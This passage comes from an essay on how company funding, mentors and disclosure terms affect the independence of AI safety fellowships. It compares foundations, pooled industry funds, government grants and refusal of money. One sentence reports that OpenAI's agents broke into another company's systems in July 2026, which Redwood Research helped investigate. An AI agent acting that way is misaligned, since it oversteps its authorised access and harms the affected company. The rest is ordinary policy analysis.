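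Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured something similar for economics in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. In their randomised survey of economists and the American public, a conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, though some kinds of conflict mattered much more than others. At that average, a paper otherwise trusted at 50 out of 100 would fall to 36. That is a material loss by most standards, so a programme that applies METR's test honestly should expect to fail it fairly often.

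A policy based on these examples could be brief:

> Board members, staff and mentors must declare any job, shares, funding, current job application or close personal tie at an AI company. Anyone with such an interest must take no part in decisions about a fellow who has criticised that company, or about whether one of its critics may speak. If a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust a decision or paper materially less, someone without the conflict must make the decision or check the paper.

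### FrontierMath and the need for permission to disclose

A programme can disclose a company's support only if its contract allows it to. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the test, and at about the same time Epoch acknowledged the funding in a new version of its paper.

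In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back for independent checks. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them.

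The late disclosure did most harm to the contributors, who could no longer decide whether they wanted to work on an OpenAI-funded test. Applicants to a sponsored course are in the same position, so they need the facts before they accept a place:

> The programme may publish this agreement, including the amount and form of the company's support, from the day both parties sign it. The programme will give every applicant, mentor and contributor a summary of the agreement before they commit.

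### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and the one companies are most likely to accept, but a well-known experiment suggests it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could study the jars closely and suggested values to the guessers.

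The guessers always earned more for accuracy, and in one group the advisers did too. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more if the guesser's estimate was high. The guessers in one of these two groups knew how the advisers were paid.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | About $16 | About $20 | About $24 |
| Average guess after the advice | About $14 | About $17 | About $18 |

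The advisers exaggerated when they had a reason to, and exaggerated more when the guessers knew about that reason. The guessers discounted the advice by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and about $6 when it was disclosed. But disclosure also raised the advice by $4, so the larger discount didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, the guessers ended up with less money and the advisers with more.

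The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, and that they may also feel a warning gives them moral permission to mislead. By the same reasoning, a mentor who begins a talk with "I work for this company, so bear that in mind" might then defend the company more warmly than they otherwise would, and newcomers might not discount what the mentor says enough.

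The advisers in the coin game couldn't refuse the conflict of interest, but in later experiments Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014). Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it and so gave better advice. A rule that directors must publish every consulting fee may therefore lead some to turn one down, although a mentor can't avoid having an employer.

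*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes another problem with disclosure. People trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A programme should therefore list mentors' interests in a document that applicants read at home, and let fellows change mentors without giving a reason.

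The size of the effect in the coin game probably doesn't carry over to a training programme. The game was a short encounter between strangers with no reputation at stake, whereas a mentor who misleads a fellow in the first week may have to face them for months. But the experiments give a good reason to combine disclosure with recusal, since a conflicted person who is recused has no chance to exaggerate.

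### One critique under weak and strong terms

Suppose a fellow is ten weeks into a 17-week fellowship that pays $3,850 a week. The fellow drafts a post arguing that the sponsor released a model before finishing a safety test it had promised to run. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company's public reports, but one paragraph repeats what a mentor said in a private meeting, that the team had run out of time.

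Under weak terms, the company may review anything fellows write for "confidential or sensitive" material, with no deadline. It may end a placement that is "no longer a good fit", and the conflict-of-interest policy only requires mentors to declare their employer. Suppose a fellow under these terms sends a draft post to their mentor, who passes it to the company's communications team. In week 12 the team asks for more context, and in week 14 it replies that the post's whole timeline is sensitive. The fellow doesn't know whether to cut a paragraph or drop the post, and can only ask the mentor, who is about to decide whether to recommend an extension. The fellowship ends in week 17 with the draft still under review, although nobody has threatened the fellow or refused permission.

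Under the strong terms, the company has 14 days to respond. It points out a wrong date, calls the title unfair and requires the fellow to remove the mentor's remark. The fellow fixes the date, keeps the title and removes the remark, adding a note that the company removed one passage about the reasons for the delay and that the argument doesn't depend on it. The post appears in week 12. The mentor is annoyed and asks to stop supervising, so the programme finds a replacement from a nonprofit. The stipend continues, and two people with no ties to the company decide on the extension.

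Strong terms can also reduce what the fellow expects to lose by publishing the post. Seven weeks' stipend is worth about $27,000, so a fellow who fears a 20% chance of dismissal under the weak terms expects to lose about $5,400, on top of the $10,000 that an earlier example assigned to a lower chance of a job. Strong terms that the fellow believes in would remove the $5,400 but leave most of the $10,000. A fellow who values speaking at $12,000 would then publish the post, but one who values it at $8,000 would probably still delete it.

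## Are the alternatives to company support more independent?

Organisers who don't like a developer's terms can seek money from foundations, a fund that several companies pay into, or a government. They can also refuse company money and manage with less. Each option reduces the developer's influence over the programme, but the organisers then depend on somebody else's goodwill.

### Foundations and their ties to the companies

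A foundation has no AI models to sell and rarely has jobs for a course's graduates, so participants who criticise a developer aren't criticising the people who pay their stipends. In alignment, however, most foundation money comes from Coefficient Giving and its main funder, Good Ventures, which together supplied about 96% of MATS's cash in 2025. Coefficient has long been close to people at AI companies.

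In 2017, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit at the time. The main purpose was a partnership with OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

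The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky married Daniela and joined Anthropic in 2025. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* listed Karnofsky as one of the foundation's five board members in June 2026.

The foundation's donors also had a financial tie to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who started the foundation with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The move removes their personal gain, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

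"We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger could point to Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Redwood's work shows that foundation money can pay for people with the skills to examine a developer. It is weaker evidence that they are free to embarrass one, because OpenAI had invited Redwood in.

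### Money that depends on share prices

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard puts at $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity.

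OpenAI has not listed yet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than the company had expected, and that OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Before the delay, one estimate was that the two listings would create $370 billion of charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, American charities would receive roughly $40 billion more a year. Only part of it would go to AI safety, but by comparison, Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

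Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and the budgets of the people who examine AI companies would similarly rise and fall with those companies' share prices. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, more than 50 times the cash MATS received in 2025.

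A donor's shares in an AI company are more likely to affect which programmes get money than to make the donor blame a bootcamp for a fall in the share price. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may happily fund a course on testing models, which the company needs, but have doubts about one that trains people to campaign for a halt to AI development. The donor may sincerely think the second course is a worse use of money. If hundreds of donors with similar jobs and friends reach the same opinion, the campaigners will struggle to find funding, even though nobody intended to deny it to them.

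The effect may be weaker because Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees disagree about many things, and some are very worried about AI. Donors who sell their shares also stop depending on the company's share price. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now their wealth is tied to the company.

### Dependence on the foundation itself

A programme with one large donor has to think about what that donor dislikes. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2017 that providing a high proportion of an organisation's funding could make the organisation dependent on Open Philanthropy and accountable mainly to it. It said it was often hesitant to do this, but had already done so with some other grantees in AI safety.

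In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could matter morally, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, though it became open to funding that work the following year. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants used up time, energy and reputation as well as money. An organisation that relied on Good Ventures in one of the areas it left could therefore lose its main income without having done anything wrong.

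One critic told Moskovitz that the changes had affected what people at Open Philanthropy felt able to do. Moskovitz deferred to the critic's knowledge of the staff, accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said this had not been the aim. Donors rarely concede this in public. But the staff were worried about displeasing a philanthropist, not an AI company. Someone on a foundation stipend may find it easier to criticise OpenAI and harder to criticise the foundation.

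### Does a charity in between cut the influence?

Bak-Coleman argues that charitable funding does not make AI evaluators independent of AI companies. Bak-Coleman traced the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that assess AI models and present themselves as independent, and repeatedly found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One evaluator's chief executive, for instance, had worked at OpenAI, at a university centre with effective altruist funding and at a philanthropic adviser.

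Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would not trust Cleaner Futures to judge an oil spill. Hearing that a donor had moved some oil shares into a trust wouldn't help much, because the objection is to the structure and how it looks from outside, whatever the individuals intend.

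The comparison is a good test of public trust, but it leaves out some differences that matter when judging influence. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and the foundation was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so its interest in the subject can't have begun as a way to protect the investment in Anthropic. A map of connections also shows only where influence is possible, not whether any occurred.

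Routing a company's money through a charity removes some of the company's power. Anthropic can't order Coefficient to stop paying MATS, whereas Conjecture could have refused to pay a bill for the programmes it housed. Shared friends, beliefs and, increasingly, wealth remain. These ties matter more for an evaluator than for a bootcamp, because an evaluator's verdict on a model is of little use if the public doesn't trust it. But a bootcamp trains future evaluators, and Bak-Coleman's argument will become stronger if Anthropic's founders and staff become the field's main donors.

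### The foundation's list of critics

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at the foundation, has written that the leading AI companies create enormous risks, that people should criticise their reckless behaviour, and that grantees do this too rarely. Some readers doubted that it happened much. Around the start of 2025, he replied with links to about 30 examples, gathered by a colleague, of staff and grantees criticising these companies. Most were posts on X, but they also included an open letter on the right to warn about AI, signed by several grantees, and an index in which grantees graded the companies' safety.

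A reader soon questioned some of the names. Muehlhauser checked with the colleague and removed two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that the foundation had never funded. One of them was Kelsey Piper, the best-known critic on the list, who had revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. Muehlhauser offered a similar post by a grantee instead. The reader also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which had for a time avoided the foundation's money because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser kept him on the list because the foundation had funded the centre before and would consider doing so again.

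Muehlhauser called the list a "convenience sample", meaning examples chosen because they were easy to find. Such a sample can still disprove the claim that nobody with this foundation's money dared to criticise an AI company in public, because that takes only one correct example and the list has many.

The list can't show how common criticism is. Fewer than 20 named people wrote the posts, and one of them, Adam Gleave, wrote six. The foundation has funded hundreds of people, so most are missing from the list, perhaps because they had no criticism, kept it to themselves, or made it somewhere the colleague didn't look. Nobody knows how many people had something critical to say, so there is no figure to compare the number of critics with.

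However, nearly half of the items come from three weeks in May and June 2024, just after Piper's article about OpenAI, and nine more come from the week that autumn when OpenAI's chief technology officer resigned. People with foundation money evidently joined in when a company was already being criticised. It takes more courage to be the first, or to criticise Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the foundation. At least one item discusses Anthropic's research. The list would be much better evidence if it were sorted by company and by whether others had already made the same complaint.

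### Funds that companies pool

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That October it announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to support outside researchers. The four companies contributed, and so did several philanthropists and foundations.

Pooled funding protects a grantee from any one company. If four companies each paid a quarter and one withdrew over a paper, the fund would still have three quarters of its money. The protection is much weaker for a grantee who criticises the whole industry. All four companies might dislike a paper arguing that governments should limit the size of new models, and none would then have a reason to defend it to the others.

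It therefore matters who chooses the grantees. At first, the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit experienced in bringing opposing parties together, administered the fund. An advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers supported it, so the companies had a voice but did not run the process. Meridian wound down in 2025, and the Forum, whose members are AI developers, took over the management. The Forum may run the process just as fairly, but a grantee who falls out with a developer can no longer turn to an administrator outside the industry.

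The fund is also unlikely to support a training programme. Its total is about half of what MATS received in cash in 2025. According to *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a grant-maker's appeal for donations, the fund concentrates on tests for dangerous abilities and on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The appeal adds that large developers fund established researchers and do little to train newcomers. That was fair until Anthropic and OpenAI began their fellowships. The appeal also claims that researchers outside the companies may be more comfortable pointing out when those companies act irresponsibly, and this claim holds up better today.

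### Government money

A government can pay for research without hoping to sell a model or hire the researchers. The largest example in alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 per project.

Some of the money came from AI companies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported the project from the beginning, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total. A researcher who sought government money to avoid OpenAI's could therefore receive both.

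The selection process gives reasonable protection. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applicants from 42 countries and helped them improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant did not influence the process and only increased the number of projects the fund could afford. This is believable for the first round, because applicants submitted their proposals months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Applicants to any later round would know that OpenAI was paying, and might choose their topics accordingly.

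People with links to the companies also advise the project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists an advisory board that includes Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first grants. UK AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board made the decisions, so the advisers may have had no part in them. Still, it is hard to assemble a panel of experts in this field without including someone with an interest in the result.

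The Alignment Project won't pay for training programmes. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists training among the ineligible costs, because UK AISI expects teams to have the skills they need already. Funds can cover doctoral students who work on a project, but applicants without evidence of successful work in the field are less likely to succeed. Lobbying is also ineligible. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and the source of its funding, so two researchers in the same scheme might have different freedom to publish.

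Governments also change their plans. In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A course that had counted on the second round would have had to find another funder within months.

The British government isn't neutral about AI companies either. It wants them to invest in Britain, and UK AISI relies on priority access to their best models. Ministers could at times find a grantee's criticism of a developer inconvenient. Government agencies interfered with some of the health trials described earlier. A research council with its own budget and a legal duty to judge proposals on merit would be a safer source of funding than a ministry that also negotiates with the companies.

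### Refusing a company's money

In May 2021, three groups that support under-represented people in AI, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP (natural language processing), announced together that they would no longer accept funding from Google. They were protesting against its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, who had recruited engineers from historically Black colleges.

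Gebru, a co-founder of Black in AI, had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google described the departure as a resignation, while Gebru described it as a firing. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. The groups concluded that they couldn't take money for work on inclusion in AI from a company that, in their view, had pushed out people who did the same work.

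The three groups gave up Google as a regular sponsor of their workshops, mentoring and travel grants. But they had other sponsors, relied heavily on volunteers and did not need Google to employ their organisers. All three continued to hold events. Refusing can cost an individual more. That March, Luke Stark, an academic in Canada, had turned down a $60,000 research award from Google for similar reasons. Stark had a university post, which most people on a training programme don't have.

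After refusing the money, the groups no longer had to thank Google at their events or worry about the next year's funding, but members who worked at Google, or hoped to, were still not independent of it. An alignment course that refused all company support would have the same limitation, since its graduates would still apply to the developers for jobs. If the developers supplied its mentors, the course would also lose more than those groups did.

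### What only the companies can supply

Programmes have a stronger case for accepting mentors and model access from companies than for accepting cash. OpenAI argues that developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Many of the people who know how such models behave in training work for the companies that train them. A newcomer taught only by outsiders may spend months on a problem that a developer's staff have already solved or know to be unimportant.

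Hiring is also part of the case for company support. If a developer will build powerful AI whatever outsiders do, it is better for that developer to have well-trained safety staff, and mentoring is a good way to find them. A course with no ties to any developer might produce independent critics whom nobody inside the companies listened to.

OpenAI also concedes that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, and describes conceptual and theoretical work as suited to independent teams. Courses on the mathematics of learning or AI governance have little need for mentors from an AI developer, but courses that teach people to test the latest models need them a lot.

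Programmes can therefore accept some kinds of company support and refuse others. A legal home and payroll services are the easiest to refuse, because charities and employers of record can supply them. Mentors' time is the hardest to replace.

### If the largest backer leaves

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. Two hypothetical programmes illustrate the effect of having more funders. Each costs £1.2 million a year and has £300,000 in reserve, enough for three months. The first gets all its funding from one foundation. The second gets £420,000 from a foundation, £300,000 from a government, £240,000 from a fund pooled by AI companies, £120,000 from a university and £120,000 from individual donors.

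| If the largest backer leaves | One foundation | Five funders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income lost | 100% | 35% |
| Yearly income left | None | £780,000 |
| Monthly shortfall | £100,000 | £35,000 |
| How long the reserve lasts | 3 months | About 8½ months |

The first programme probably has to close unless it finds a new backer within a term. The second can run for most of a year while it looks for one, or continue indefinitely with a third fewer participants.

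The mixed programme is only this safe if its funders would leave for different reasons. Suppose its foundation relies on donors who hold AI shares, and its individual donors work at AI companies. A crash in those shares could end support from the foundation, the individual donors and the companies' pooled fund at once. The programme would then lose 65% of its income, leaving a monthly shortfall of £65,000, and its reserve would last less than five months. Organisers should therefore check where each funder's money comes from, as well as how many funders they have.

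A programme with more funders also has more people it might offend. Suppose that a controversial lecture has a 2% chance of driving away any given funder, and that each decides separately. The programme funded by a single foundation then has a 2% chance of losing it and closing. The mixed programme has a nearly 10% chance of losing at least one of its five funders. The expected loss of income is £24,000 in both cases, but no single departure would close the mixed programme, so its director can risk holding the lecture.

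If the lecture criticises an AI developer, though, the companies' fund has the most obvious reason to object, and it provides a fifth of the mixed programme's budget. The first programme takes nothing from the companies. If its foundation has no ties to them and promises a year's notice before it stops paying, its director may feel freer to invite the critic than a director with five funders would. But if the foundation's wealth is in the developer's shares, the director has more to fear, because the programme has no other income.
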